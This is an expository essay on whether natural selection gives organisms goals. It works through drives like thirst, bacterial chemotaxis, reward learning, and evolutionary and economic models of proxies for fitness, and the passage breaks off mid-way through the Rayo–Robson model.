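# Whether natural selection gives organisms goals: hunger, thirst and other evolved drives

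## The argument and the ideas it uses

An animal that is short of water walks to a place where it has drunk before, goes around obstacles, tries somewhere else if the place is dry, and turns to other things after drinking. Most people would say that water is the animal's goal, but this can mean several things. It might mean only that such walks usually end at water, as rivers end at the sea. It might mean that thirst exists because it kept the animal's ancestors alive. Or it might mean that something inside the animal now ranks having water above lacking it and steers the animal accordingly.

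Natural selection is the process by which heritable traits spread when their bearers leave more offspring than others do. It has no foresight, yet it has produced creatures that look for food, water, warmth and mates, apparently for their own sake. One line of argument holds that selection for the propagation of genes tends to produce internal states such as hunger and thirst, and that these states work as goals. Most steps in the argument rely on evolutionary biology, and the last relies on philosophy.

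### Selection, fitness and the gene's-eye view

In *Teleological Explanations in Evolutionary Biology*, Ayala (1970) defines natural selection as differential reproduction, meaning that some genes and combinations of genes pass to the next generation more often, on average, than their alternatives. Differences in survival, mating success and number of young all contribute.

His worked example uses a strain of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* that cannot grow without the amino acid histidine. A few cells in a cubic centimetre of broth multiply to between two and three billion within hours. About one in a hundred million carries a mutation that protects it from the antibiotic streptomycin, which makes twenty or thirty resistant cells. When the experimenter adds streptomycin, only these survive, and a few hours later their descendants number in the billions. When the experimenter moves these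 to a plate with streptomycin but no histidine, about a hundred cells start colonies because they have a mutation that lets them grow without histidine. The chance of both mutations arising together in one cell is roughly four in ten million billion. Two rounds of selection, under conditions the experimenter chose, routinely produce cells with both mutations even though nothing in the bacteria aims at that result.

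An organism's fitness is the number of gene copies it is expected to contribute to later generations. In simple models, this is its expected number of offspring. Ayala treats the fitness of a genetic variant as an average over all the individuals that carry it and all the environments in which the population lives. Suppose half of a population lives in dry country and half in wet, and a variant makes its carriers drink sooner. Carriers raise three young in dry country and one in wet, while the others raise one in dry country and two in wet. Carriers average two young and the others average one and a half, so the variant spreads, even though it is a handicap to the half of its carriers that live in wet country.

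Individuals die, but copies of their genes persist in their descendants, so many biologists analyse natural selection in terms of genes. Williams summarised this gene's-eye view in *The Scientific Study of Adaptation*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Adaptation and Natural Selection*. He wrote that selection of a gene depends on its average effectiveness in producing individuals able to maximise its representation in future generations. A bird that feeds its nestlings gives up food and effort it could have used to stay alive. But the nestlings carry copies of its genes, including any that promote feeding, so those genes can spread even if feeding the young makes the parent less likely to survive.

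### Drives and proxies

Many bodily processes run only within a narrow range of conditions. Ayala explains that selection favours mechanisms that restore those conditions when the environment disturbs them. For example, people sweat in the heat and shiver in the cold. Such responses keep bodily quantities within bounds, which biologists call homeostasis. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha 2022) takes a standard example from the philosopher Ernest Nagel, the regulation that keeps human blood at about 90 percent water.

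Kidneys can slow water loss but cannot replace what is lost, so the animal eventually has to find water and drink. A drive, such as thirst, is an internal state that signals a need of this kind and pushes the animal to meet it. Thirst changes what the animal prefers, and the change reverses once the animal has drunk, unlike a lasting memory of where the water is.

The difference between a drive for water and a drive for offspring is important to the argument. In this argument, water and food are proxies, which are detectable quantities that correlate with fitness and that behaviour aims at instead of fitness. Williams gives an early example, a primitive human instinct to choose the sweetest fruit. It normally led people to ripe, nutritious fruit, but now leads many to eat more candy than fruit. He took such cases as signs of "economical adaptations", in which a simple preference evolves wherever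 it would have worked as well as a mechanism that required more resources.

### Two ways to answer "why"

A biologist can explain why swallows fly south for the winter by the physiological cues that set them off or by the advantage that migration gave their ancestors. Dresow and Love (2023) use this example in *Teleonomy* to explain a distinction that the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr drew in 1961. A proximate explanation describes the mechanism at work now, and an ultimate explanation describes the selective advantage that led the trait to evolve. *Cause and Effect in Biology Revisited* (Laland, Sterelny and colleagues, 2011) summarises Mayr's view that the two address different questions and are not alternatives. Mayr said in a Web of Stories interview that a full explanation of any biological phenomenon requires both.

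Laland and colleagues question whether the division between proximate and ultimate causes is still useful in biology, since the two can interact. Organisms can change their surroundings, and those changes can affect how selection acts on them. The argument about drives is compatible with this interaction, because it assumes only that knowing why a mechanism evolved is not enough to know how it works.

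That point is easy to miss because biologists often put ultimate explanations in psychological language. Worker honeybees eat eggs laid by other workers, and a biologist might say that they want the queen's offspring reared instead. Okasha accepts the phrase as a metaphor for the behaviour's evolutionary function. He rejects it as a proximate explanation because a bee's nervous system is too simple and its behaviour too rigid, and the bee is "simply obeying its hormonal impulses". So citing the reproductive advantage of drinking is not enough to show that a thirsty animal has a goal. Any such goal would have to be found in the mechanisms that produce the animal's behaviour.

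### Evolution's goal, a trait's function and an animal's goal

Three claims are confused in discussions of purpose in nature: that evolution has a goal, that a trait has a function, and that an animal has a goal. The argument about drives concerns the third.

Ayala describes natural selection as a process that tends towards no particular kind of organism, cannot respond to challenges that have not yet arrived, and has ended in extinction for most species that ever lived. The older theory of orthogenesis, which once had serious defenders, held that an intrinsic drive pushes lineages in a fixed direction. Mayr (1992) recounts in *The Idea of Teleology* that this theory collapsed around the 1940s, when closer study of fossils failed to find the perfect series it predicted and nobody could supply a genetic mechanism.

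Ayala is still willing to call reproductive fitness the goal of natural selection, in the sense of its regular result. Mayr would object to the word "goal", because he separates goals from endpoints. His examples are a piece of hot iron, which cools to the temperature of its surroundings, and a river, which reaches the ocean. He says natural laws produce both outcomes automatically, and neither process has a goal. The two writers disagree mostly about wording, since both deny that evolution heads for any preconceived form. But a process can reliably end somewhere without having a goal, so the fact that an organism's walks end at water doesn't by itself show that reaching water is its goal.

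Functions belong to traits. On the view that ties function to selection, a trait's function is the effect for which selection favoured it in the past. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping sound, but Zerella notes in *Teleological Explanations* that only the pumping helped ancestral animals survive, so on this view the heart's function is to pump. Williams asked for evidence before calling an effect a function, because a beneficial or striking effect may be accidental. He was willing to say that turtles come ashore in order to lay their eggs, but he denied that lemmings go into the water in order to kill themselves.

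Having a function is different from having a goal. Okasha observes that a stag's antlers have a function, but it makes no sense to ask what their goal is. Even when a behaviour has both, the two can differ. The philosopher Larry Wright's example was freshwater plankton that move up and down over the day. Experiments with artificial light can show that the goal of this movement is to keep the light around them roughly constant. Wright thought its function was to secure a steady supply of oxygen, while Okasha thinks it is more likely something like avoiding predators. On both accounts, the plankton follow light but benefit from something else that varies with it.

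Thirst differs from this case because drinking helps the animal survive and so reproduce, whereas light only accompanies the plankton's safety. Okasha points out that when behaviour leads to a goal and the goal leads to a benefit, achieving the goal itself raises fitness, so the goal has as good a claim as the benefit to be the behaviour's function. Getting water can therefore be both the function of thirst and the thirsty animal's goal. Function and goal don't always match, as the plankton show, so inferring one from the other needs checking.

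### Teleology and teleonomy

Teleology is the explanation of something by the end or purpose it serves. The word comes from the Greek *telos* (goal) and *logos* (account). "The animal is walking to the river in order to drink" is a teleological explanation. Writers also use "teleology" for the goal-directed behaviour being explained.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996) lists four reasons Mayr gave for the unease about explanations that appeal to goals. They seem to posit a special life force, to make the future cause the past, to conflict with explanation by mechanisms, and to attribute minds to things that have none. The second worry is easiest to see with thirst. An animal walks to the river before it drinks, and it may find the river dry, so a present state of the animal, not the drink, must cause the walk.

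By the middle of the twentieth century, these worries had made some biologists so cautious that their wording became awkward. They would say that a turtle came ashore and laid its eggs, but not that it came ashore to lay them. The biologist Colin Pittendrigh thought this caution was misplaced. In a 1958 chapter on adaptation and behaviour, he proposed the word "teleonomic" for all end-directed systems, so that biologists could describe goal-directedness without implying that goals act backwards in time to bring about their own fulfilment. He blamed that implication on Aristotle. Dresow and Love reply that Aristotle never held this view and carefully distinguished a thing's purpose from what produces it. Ayala reads Aristotle the same way.

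The new word, "teleonomy", soon had several meanings. Williams used it for the study of adaptation. Mayr complained that Pittendrigh had not defined it rigorously, and restricted it to processes that are goal-directed because of a program, chiefly a genetic one. The program exists before the process starts, so no backward causation is involved. Dresow and Love conclude that biology can do without the term. The argument about drives needs only a broad sense, in which teleonomy is the goal-directedness of organisms, understood as a product of evolution, with no foresight or backward causation. Used this way, the word names the phenomenon without explaining it.

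### The argument in six steps

The steps call for different kinds of support, from breeding experiments to conceptual analysis.

1. Selection favours behaviour that propagates genes. Support for this comes from heritable differences in behaviour and their measurable effects on reproduction. The claim is about averages over past environments, so one animal that behaves ruinously does not refute it.

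2. In variable environments, this favours organisms with an internal evaluation, one that ranks states or outcomes and steers behaviour towards those it ranks higher. Such machinery costs energy and time, and a fixed response may do just as well where little changes. Models have to set the costs against the gains, and experiments or simulations have to compare steady surroundings with changeable ones.

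3. Fitness itself cannot be the thing evaluated. This is mainly an argument about information. Fitness is an average over many carriers and many places, which no single animal observes, and young arrive long after most of the choices that affected them. A defender must show how little an animal could learn about the effect of one meal on its descendants in time to act on it.

4. Selection therefore favours evaluation of proxies that correlate with fitness. The correlation must have held where the animal's ancestors lived. Behaviour should also follow the proxy when the two come apart, and an experimenter can arrange that, as with artificial light and plankton.

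5. These proxies are organised so that some serve others. Ayala distinguishes the specific end that each feature of an organism serves from reproductive success, to which all of them contribute, and Williams wanted biologists to draw up a hierarchy of adaptations. But a biologist can draw up such a hierarchy for a cactus. For drives the evidence has to come from inside the animal: whether it values a path only for the water at the end, for instance, and what it does when hunger and thirst pull in different directions.

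6. The drives therefore act as goals. Here experiments need help from philosophy, because the answer depends on whether a goal requires a mental representation or only persistent, flexible behaviour. The "therefore" needs its own defence too. Selection might be what makes a drive a goal, or it might only explain how animals came to have drives that count as goals for some other reason.

A problem with one step does not always undermine the others. If internal evaluation is advantageous only in some environments, the conclusion covers fewer animals. If drives are only loosely ordered, hunger and thirst could each still be a goal, though not parts of a single system. If some animals could track fitness directly, proxies would be less useful, and the goal might be offspring rather than water. If the last step fails, the biology of thirst is unaffected, but the claim that selection has given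 the animal a goal loses its support.

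## How selection builds organisms that evaluate their options

The second step of the argument is that changeable surroundings favour organisms that evaluate their options internally. This doesn't require a brain, since the bacterium *E. coli* does a very simple version of it with a handful of proteins.

### How a bacterium tells better from worse

Chemotaxis is movement guided by chemicals. *E. coli* swims by rotating six to eight filaments called flagella. When they turn counterclockwise, they bundle together and push the cell along a fairly straight "run". When they turn clockwise, they separate and the cell "tumbles", staying in about the same place but turning to face a new direction. On average, a run lasts about one second and a tumble about a tenth of a second, according to *Excitation and Adaptation in Bacteria*. With no chemical to guide it, the cell wanders at random.

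An *E. coli* cell is too small to usefully compare the concentration of an attractant at its front and back. Random jostling turns it around before it could get a reliable reading, as Endres explains in *Is E. coli good at chemotaxis?* (2026). Instead, the cell compares concentrations over time. When attractants bind to its receptors, they slow an enzyme that produces the tumbling signal, so the cell tumbles less and runs longer as the concentration rises. Other enzymes add methyl groups to the receptors or remove them, and *Importance of Multiple Methylation Sites in Escherichia coli Chemotaxis* describes this as a short-term memory that lets the cell compare the present concentration with that of a few seconds ago. If the concentration levels off, tumbling returns to its usual rate. The cell therefore responds to changes in concentration rather than the absolute level, as *Optimal chemotactic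 responses in stochastic environments* points out.

Only the length of the runs changes. Suppose a cell swims at 30 micrometres per second, and its runs average 1.2 seconds when it heads towards the food and 0.8 seconds when it heads away. One average run in each direction takes it 36 micrometres forwards and 24 back, so it ends up 12 micrometres closer to the food without having worked out where the food was.

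Endres (2026) argues in *Robust chemotaxis beyond sensing limits* that this method withstands noise well. Random errors lengthen some runs and shorten others, whatever the direction, so in shallow gradients they average out and the bias towards food remains. A slime mould cell is big enough to compare its two sides and choose a direction, but errors then affect that choice, so it steers worse as the signal gets noisier.

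The bacterium needs this robustness because it uses little of the information that reaches it. Henry Mattingly and colleagues, whose work Endres reviews, found that *E. coli* uses only about 1 percent of the information that arriving molecules carry. In their simulations, an ideal cell that used all of it climbed chemical gradients only a few times faster. Even with such a crude evaluation, chemotaxis gives bacteria a fitness advantage over undirected swimming where chemicals are unevenly spread, according to *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules* (2024).

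The bacterium's tumbling signal falls when conditions improve and rises when they get worse, and the cell's movement changes accordingly. *Rhizobial Chemotaxis and Motility Systems at Work in the Soil* notes that the attractants are compounds that benefit the cell and the repellents are ones that harm it. The cell is therefore evaluating its conditions, because it sorts them into better and worse before they have helped or killed it. Farnsworth (2018), in *How Organisms Gained Causal Independence and How It Might Be Quantified*, describes the whole system as a simple automaton, a machine whose inputs and present state fix its next state. This is compatible with evaluation, since an internal evaluation can be purely mechanical. However, the bacterium evaluates only a short list of chemicals and uses the result to control only one kind of response.

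### Vicarious selectors

Donald Campbell, who founded the field of evolutionary epistemology, called mechanisms of this sort vicarious selectors. He started from blind variation and selective retention, in which organisms produce trials without foresight, the bad ones disappear and the good ones remain. According to Principia Cybernetica Web, he then proposed that once an organism has retained something that worked, it can use it to screen new trials before the environment does. This internal screen is vicarious because it stands in for natural selection.

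Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, gives the example of a poisonous berry that tastes bitter. If animals could not taste bitterness, those that ate the berries would die, and over generations selection would remove the tendency to eat them. An animal that can taste bitterness spits the berry out and survives, so taste eliminates the bad response without the animal having to die.

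Heylighen uses vicarious selectors to explain where values come from. He defines values as systematic preferences and thinks organisms acquired them as they accumulated selectors, adding newer, more abstract ones to the old. The first selector was the cell membrane, which lets nutrients in and keeps toxins out, and chemotaxis also came early. Selectors sometimes fail, as when an animal eats a sweet fruit that is poisonous, but lineages whose selectors fail systematically die out.

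He moves too quickly from selection to values. The fact that organisms which failed to survive, grow and reproduce are gone shows only that the survivors' ancestors behaved in ways that let them survive and reproduce, and fixed responses could have done that. It doesn't justify his assumption that the remaining organisms have an inherent value system aimed at fitness. His membrane example makes the problem worse. If a membrane has values because it lets some molecules through and blocks others, then every cell has values, and the second step of his argument is true but we learn almost nothing about thirst from it.

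Christensen and Hooker (1999), in *The Organization of Knowledge*, make the related complaint that Campbell doesn't explain what makes a mechanism a stand-in for something else. They propose looking at how the mechanism regulates the organism's behaviour and internal state, which is a good way to approach the berry. The neuroscientist Edmund Rolls (2025), in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, notes that animals still accept sweet solutions and reject bitter ones when only the brainstem controls their behaviour, so spitting out the berry may be a reflex. But Rolls's *Emotion, motivation, decision-making, the orbitofrontal cortex, anterior cingulate cortex, and the amygdala* (2023) lists bitterness as an inborn punisher, something an animal will act to escape or avoid in whatever way it can. An animal that learns to walk past the bush is doing more than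 spitting out the berry. Both responses protect the animal from poison, so we can't tell which one it has just from knowing that bitterness evolved as a warning.

### Why genes specify rewards

Rolls defines a reward as anything an animal will work for. He distinguishes working for a reward from two simpler kinds of behaviour. A taxis is a fixed movement towards or away from a stimulus, such as the single-celled *Euglena* swimming towards light. A reflex is a fixed response to a stimulus, such as pulling a limb away from something painful.

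To show that an animal is working for a reward, an experimenter has to establish that it could have learned a different response to get it. Rolls gives the example of a rat that can learn either to raise or to lower its tail for a piece of food. Wiring from the sight of food to one particular movement could not explain both. The two movements have in common that they get the rat the food. The experimenter has to run the test before long practice turns the action into a habit, because a habit can continue even when the animal is full.

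By this standard a bacterium has no rewards, and Rolls classes movement up a chemical gradient as a taxis. He also uses the word "drive" more narrowly, for cases where an animal can make only a fixed response. In the wider sense used here, thirst is a drive whether the animal's responses are fixed or flexible.

Rolls argues that selection produces animals that work for rewards because genes can specify rewards more simply than responses. An animal's food might hang from a branch, lie under a stone or float in a pond. Genes that specified responses would need to specify at least three, and more whenever the food turned up somewhere new. If genes instead make a sweet taste rewarding when the animal is short of energy, the animal can learn how to get the food.

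The animal first learns to associate the sight of a fruit with its taste, which can take a single trial. It then learns by trial and error which action gets the fruit. This second stage is usually slower, but an action it has already learned for one reward may work for another. All the rewards can share the same learning mechanisms, so each new reward adds little to what the genes have to specify.

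Rolls thinks there may be about a hundred inborn rewards and punishers, including the taste of salt for an animal short of salt, a pleasant touch and pain. Genes don't have to provide an inborn reward or punisher for every need. An animal that lacks a vitamin may not at first prefer food that contains it. But if the animal's bodily state improves some time after it eats the food, it associates the improvement with the flavour and chooses that food afterwards.

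Rolls's argument is about design, and he does not count the genes that either arrangement would need. Genes must also specify the learning machinery, and an animal that learns by trial and error suffers the consequences of its errors. The saving therefore depends on how many needs the animal has and how many ways there are to meet them. Rolls accepts that a few fixed responses to a few stimuli can be useful, and gives the example of chickens pecking at small grains. However, his 2023 list includes pecking as a reward for chickens and pigeons. The two designs can evidently overlap, since selection may make a bird peck at grain by making pecking rewarding.

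### An internal estimate of fitness

Rolls compares two ways for genes to influence behaviour but doesn't have them compete. In *What does Maxwell's demon want from life?* (2014), J. H. van Hateren presents a model in which organisms with an internal evaluation compete against organisms without one. The demon in the title comes from a thought experiment in physics. It is an imaginary being that observes gas molecules and uses what it learns to turn heat into useful work, such as lifting a weight.

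Van Hateren points out that everyone assumes the demon wants to produce work. An "anti-demon" could make the same observations and use them to waste as much work as possible. To explain why a demon would have one goal and not the other, he supposes that demons reproduce, that they can do so only by successfully lifting the weight, and that their offspring differ slightly from them. The model uses these symbols:

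- *h* is a demon's hereditary type, treated as a position on a scale.
- *E* is the state of the environment, which keeps changing unpredictably and determines which types do best.
- *n* is the number of demons of a given type.
- *f* is fitness, the number of offspring a demon can expect in a lifetime. It depends on *h*, on *E* and on how crowded the population is.
- *τ* is a typical lifetime.
- *λ* is the amount by which offspring tend to differ from their parent.
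- *f̂* ("f-hat") is the demon's internal estimate of its own fitness.

Without mutation, the number of demons of each type changes at the rate

dn/dt = n(f − 1)/τ

If there are 1,000 demons of a type with a fitness of 1.2 and a lifetime of 100 time steps, they increase by two per step. With a fitness of 0.8 they decrease by two per step. Mutation spreads the offspring over neighbouring types, which gives

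dn/dt = [Λ ∗ (nf) − n]/τ

Here Λ is a bell curve of width *λ*, and ∗ means that the offspring of each type are spread out according to that curve. With a fixed *λ*, this is ordinary evolution by natural selection. Van Hateren instead lets *λ* depend on *f̂*, so that demons with a low estimate have more varied offspring.

He had already simulated the idea in *Active causation and the origin of meaning* (2013), with the rule *λ* = 3.6/(f̂ + 0.1). An organism that estimates its fitness at 1.7 has a *λ* of 2, and one that estimates it at 0.2 has a *λ* of 12. The thriving organism's offspring resemble it, which makes sense because much environmental change is slow. Most of the struggling organism's offspring will do even worse than their parent, but its line was probably going to die out anyway. If one of the offspring happens to suit the new conditions, its descendants can multiply exponentially.

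Van Hateren ran 100 competitions between a population that followed this rule and one with a fixed *λ*, trying fixed values from 0.5 to 3.5. The population that followed the rule won every time, even when the other population's *λ* was close to the best fixed value.

In a second version, the organism's behaviour varies as well as its heredity. Each behaviour lasts about 4 time steps in a life of about 100. When the organism's estimate of its fitness is high, it mostly carries on as before, and when the estimate is low, it is more likely to try something quite different. The population that followed this rule again won all 100 competitions, this time against populations that used the estimate only for their heredity and varied their behaviour by a fixed amount. The bacterium's runs and tumbles are similar in that an internal signal controls how often the cell makes a random change. But the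 bacterium responds to whether conditions are improving, whereas van Hateren's organism responds to how good they are.

An organism that overestimates its fitness when conditions are bad will not vary enough, and its line may die out. If it underestimates its fitness when conditions are good, it will produce offspring unlike itself even though its own type was working well. The way an organism estimates its fitness is heritable and can mutate, so van Hateren expects lineages with better estimates to replace those with worse ones. In *A Unifying Theory of Biological Function* (2017), he compares the estimate to a thermometer reading, which should roughly follow the temperature but is not the temperature itself.

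Van Hateren's simulations didn't test whether selection would make poor estimates of fitness more accurate. He set the estimate, *f̂*, equal to the actual fitness, *f*, and then checked that modest errors, such as being 10 percent off about the maximum possible fitness, gave similar results. If modest errors make little difference, selection against them may also be weak, so we can learn little from the model about how accurate the estimates would become.

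Every rival population in the simulations kept the variation under test, hereditary or behavioural, at a fixed level. None raised it in response to a simpler signal than overall fitness, such as a shortage of food. The simulations are good evidence that organisms can benefit from changing more when things are going badly, but they don't show that an organism needs a single running estimate of its fitness to do this. Van Hateren says that the existence of such an estimate in real organisms is a theoretical conjecture. His nearest evidence is that cells under stress often raise their mutation rates.

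In one simulation, van Hateren tied the mutation rate to a trait that had no effect on fitness. One in four hereditary types had a low rate and the rest had a high one. The population accumulated in the low-rate types because lineages left them more slowly. So an internal function that controls variation can influence where a lineage ends up even when the function is unrelated to fitness. Van Hateren calls this an implicit goal, which is why he calls the function a goal-function. He adds that such a function will last only if it improves fitness.

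Van Hateren calls high fitness (*f*) an "as if" goal. Organisms tend to have high fitness because those with low fitness leave fewer descendants, and he compares this to the tendency of excited physical systems to fall to lower energy states. He calls a high value of *f̂*, the organism's estimate of its own fitness, a genuine goal because the estimate is a variable inside the organism that affects what the organism or its lineage does next.

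This may not be enough to count as having a goal. Sand on a vibrating plate also collects where the shaking is weakest, and nobody thinks the sand has a goal. Van Hateren could reply that the plate contains no estimate of anything and that selection did not shape it. Whether those differences make *f̂* a goal is a philosophical question, but the second step doesn't depend on the answer. It requires only that organisms that evaluate how they are doing can outcompete organisms that don't.

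### When a fixed response is enough

Many organisms do well with very little evaluation. Because a plant gets its energy from light, it rarely needs to do anything about light except bend towards it. Many insects also rely heavily on fixed responses. Worker honeybees, which eat each other's eggs, seem to be an example.

Whether an animal does better by adjusting its behavior or by using a fixed response can depend on how reliable its surroundings are. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a fixed response to some cue is right 95 times out of 100. An animal that checks its results and adjusts is right 98 times, but its extra machinery and its mistakes while learning reduce its success by the equivalent of five right responses. That leaves it with 93, so the fixed response does better. If the surroundings become less reliable, the fixed response might be right only 60 times and the adjustable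 animal 90 times. After the same reduction, the adjustable animal is ahead by 85 to 60.

Whether evaluating options is useful therefore depends on how the surroundings change. Van Hateren chose an environment with both slow changes, which heredity could follow, and fast ones, which only behaviour could follow. If conditions changed only over many generations, inherited responses could keep up on their own. If they changed faster than an animal could act, evaluating them would be useless, because the result would be out of date by the time the animal used it. Differences from place to place matter too. Chemotaxis would not help a bacterium in a perfectly mixed broth, where no direction is better than another.

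An organism benefits from trying different behaviour when it has no ready-made response to a change. Familiar kinds of change don't call for this flexibility, even when they are frequent. Van Hateren expects organisms to handle foreseeable problems through ordinary control circuits, as when a cell that runs short of one nutrient switches to another.

Van Hateren's simulations show that an organism benefits from being able to vary its behaviour, but they leave out the drawbacks, so they don't show that the benefit outweighs them. He notes that whether this ability evolves in practice depends on drawbacks such as needing extra resources and taking longer to mature. Evaluating options also takes time. Someone who touches a hot pan gains nothing by considering the alternatives, and people still have a reflex that pulls the hand away. According to Rolls, the more flexible systems evolved on top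 of the reflexes, which kept working.

Thirst shows why an animal might need both fixed responses and the ability to evaluate its options. A fixed response is enough for the kidneys, since saving water nearly always helps when the body is short of it. A plant in dry soil can grow its roots deeper, and it has few other options because it can't move elsewhere. But an animal looking for water may find that the nearest pool has dried up or has a predator beside it, so no single movement is always the right response. An animal that can recognise water as worth having and try different ways of reaching it has a clear advantage over one that always does the same thing.

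## Why animals want food and water and not simply offspring

Selection favours whatever leaves the most gene copies, yet a thirsty animal seems to want water for its own sake, as an intrinsic goal. If the animal evaluated its options only by how many offspring they produced, it would drink only because drinking helps it to have young. Water would then be an instrumental goal, an outcome that an organism pursues because it leads to another goal. According to the third and fourth steps of the argument, no animal can use fitness itself as its standard for evaluating options, so selection favours animals that evaluate proxies, such as food and water.

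Several economists have built mathematical models of these two steps. Economists call how much an individual values something its "utility", and they usually take people's tastes as given. In *Information, evolution and utility*, Samuelson and Swinkels (2006) asked where those tastes come from, and why people value anything besides successful descendants if those are all that counts in evolution. Most of their examples are about people, but the reasoning applies to any animal that forms estimates and acts on them.

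### What an animal would have to know

An animal that judged each meal by its effect on its offspring could not tell which meals had helped, because it would have eaten many by the time its young arrived. Sex also rarely leads to a birth. Samuelson and Swinkels cite an estimate that a random sexual encounter between humans does so about 2 percent of the time, so someone who judged sex only by births would see about 49 failures for every success. Famines can be even rarer. After generations of plenty, an animal relying on its own experience would see no reason to store fat, even though a famine could come the next year, and it could not learn from any mistake that killed it.

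The animal also doesn't know how its choices lead to offspring. Carrots supply vitamin A, which affects health in several ways, and health affects reproduction. Selection can adjust a taste for carrots without any individual knowing this. Individuals vary in how much they like carrots, and those whose taste leads to the best choices leave more descendants. Selection would need far more trial and error to give an animal inborn knowledge of vitamin A and its effects. Samuelson and Swinkels compare this with language. People seem to have some inborn knowledge of basic grammar, and a fairly complete description of it takes a couple of dozen pages. A summary of what scientists know about nutrition would take thousands, and would probably still guide us less well than our tastes do.

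Rayo and Robson (2012) give the example of mate choice in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*. Nobody is born knowing that the compatibility of two parents' immune systems affects their children, but people seem to like the smell of compatible mates.

A bigger brain could work out more of these connections, but it would have drawbacks. Human brains use an unusual amount of energy, infants' large heads make childbirth dangerous, and children take many years to mature.

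Despite these obstacles, it is logically possible to pursue fitness directly. In Samuelson and Swinkels's model, an individual that fully understood the causes and probabilities at work would do strictly better if it valued only descendants. An animal could also have a rough internal estimate of fitness, like the one in van Hateren's model, but it would have to base that estimate on proxies it can detect, such as its energy reserves.

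### A taste that corrects a misjudgement

In Samuelson and Swinkels's model, an animal makes one decision, which we can take to be whether to eat some food. "Success" means surviving long enough to reproduce. Eating may be risky because a rival is guarding the food, and not eating may be risky because there is a drought. The model uses these quantities:

- *D* is the true gain from eating, meaning the chance of success if the animal eats minus the chance if it doesn't.
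- *d* is the animal's estimate of that gain.
- *y* is the utility of eating itself, on a scale where success is worth 1 and failure 0.

The animal eats if

y + d > 0

If *y* is zero, the animal cares only about success and eats whenever it thinks eating will improve its chances. If *y* is positive, it also values eating for its own sake, and will eat even when it thinks doing so slightly reduces its chances.

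To find the best *y*, consider the cases in which the animal is undecided, where *d* equals −*y*. A slightly higher *y* would make it eat in those cases and would change nothing else. If eating in those cases is beneficial on average, animals with a slightly higher *y* will succeed more often. If it is harmful on average, animals with a slightly lower *y* will do better. Selection stops pushing *y* in either direction only when the average true gain in those cases is zero:

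E[D | d = −y] = 0

The left side is the average of *D* over all cases in which the animal's estimate is −*y*. The result assumes that the average true gain never falls as the estimate rises.

Suppose the true gain is related to the estimate by

E[D | d] = 0.1 + 0.5d

When this animal thinks eating makes no difference, eating actually improves its chances by 10 percentage points on average. Putting −*y* in place of *d* gives 0.1 − 0.5y = 0, so the best *y* is 0.2. Three cases show the effect:

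| Animal's estimate (*d*) | Average true gain | Choice if *y* = 0 | Choice if *y* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | −0.05 | Doesn't eat | Doesn't eat |
| −0.1 | +0.05 | Doesn't eat | Eats |
| +0.1 | +0.15 | Eats | Eats |

The taste for eating corrects the mistake in the middle row without changing the other two choices. A stronger taste, such as a *y* of 0.4, would make the animal also eat in the first row, where eating reduces its chances.

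The best *y* depends on the animal's errors when it is nearly undecided, which can differ from its average error. Suppose this animal's estimates average 0.4. The true gain then averages 0.3, so the animal usually overestimates the gain from eating, but it still does best with an added taste for eating. The overestimates do no harm because eating is the right choice in those cases anyway.

The best taste is also stronger when the animal's estimates are less informative. If the true gain were 0.1 + 0.1d, the best *y* would be 1. The animal would then eat unless it was certain that eating would turn sure success into sure failure. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest that this is why people can't go without blinking for long. We rarely have reliable information that not blinking would be a good idea, so the urge to blink overrides almost any opinion we form.

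### When the best taste is zero

An animal that processed its information flawlessly would need no taste for eating. Whether it estimated a gain of 0.1 or zero, the actual gain would match the estimate on average, so the best *y* would be zero. The animal would still make mistakes because its information is incomplete, but no added taste could reduce them.

An animal could misjudge large gains and losses in offspring and still need no taste for eating, as long as its estimates were right on average when they came to zero. But Samuelson and Swinkels show that this would be a coincidence, which a small change in the environment would usually end.

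They illustrate this with an animal that knows exactly how likely it is to succeed if it eats. That chance is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If the animal doesn't eat, its chance is always one in three, but it doesn't know this and relies on a worthless clue that is equally likely to suggest any chance from 0 to 1. The best *y* is one third. An animal that values only success succeeds 50 percent of the time. Adding the taste for eating raises this to about 52.5 percent, and knowing the true one-in-three chance would raise it to about 55.6 percent, so the taste partly makes up for the missing knowledge.

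In the model, selection cannot make the animal's estimates right in every situation, because the animal has to use the same rule to turn every clue into an estimate, whether the clue is about a rival or a drought. A better rule might remove the need for a taste in one situation but would be wrong in others. Samuelson and Swinkels admit that a single rule for everything is unrealistic, but they defend it as a simple way to represent how coarse an animal's information processing must be compared with the variety of situations it meets. The conclusion depends on this coarseness, because if selection could supply the right rule for each situation, the animal would need to value only success.

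The same limitation can explain why seeing food makes an animal want it more. A person may know the dangers of a hunt well but have little idea whether it is safe to skip a the steak in front of them, because famine is hard to predict. Suppose the best *y* is 0.2 for food the animal must hunt and 0.5 for food in front of it. No single *y* fits both cases, but an animal with a *y* of 0.2 would choose correctly in both if it also lost 0.3 in utility whenever it left visible food uneaten. Samuelson and Swinkels think this is why people put the cashews away before dinner. Their explanation doesn't require a mismatch between modern life and the past, since discomfort at leaving visible food uneaten would have been useful in the ancestral environment too.

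### What ancestors' experience adds

In Rayo and Robson's model, the animal reasons correctly from what it knows but lacks some relevant information. They describe this as what economists call a principal-agent problem, in which one party relies on another to act for it, as the owner of a firm relies on a manager who knows more about the firm's daily running. Here the owner is "Nature", which has one piece of information, *s*, and the manager is the animal, which has another, *t*.

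"Knowing *s*" is shorthand for a long history in which animals whose tastes suited the lasting features of their environment left more descendants. One such feature is that fatty food is a good source of energy. The local information, *t*, might be where the prey is today, how strong it looks and what else there is to eat.

A simple case shows how a taste can combine the two. Let *x* be how much more than usual the animal eats of some food, with negative values meaning less. Let *a* be the benefit of each extra unit, which varies with conditions, and let fitness be

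ax − x²/2

The second term is the penalty for departing from the usual amount. The animal would do best to choose *x* = *a*, but it doesn't know *a*. Suppose *a* follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and *s* and *t* each equal *a* plus an independent error with mean 0 and variance 1.

The best estimate of *a* is then the mean of the overall average (0), the ancestral information *s* and the local information *t*, so the best action is (s + t)/3. An animal that wants only offspring and knows only *t* takes the mean of 0 and *t* and chooses t/2.

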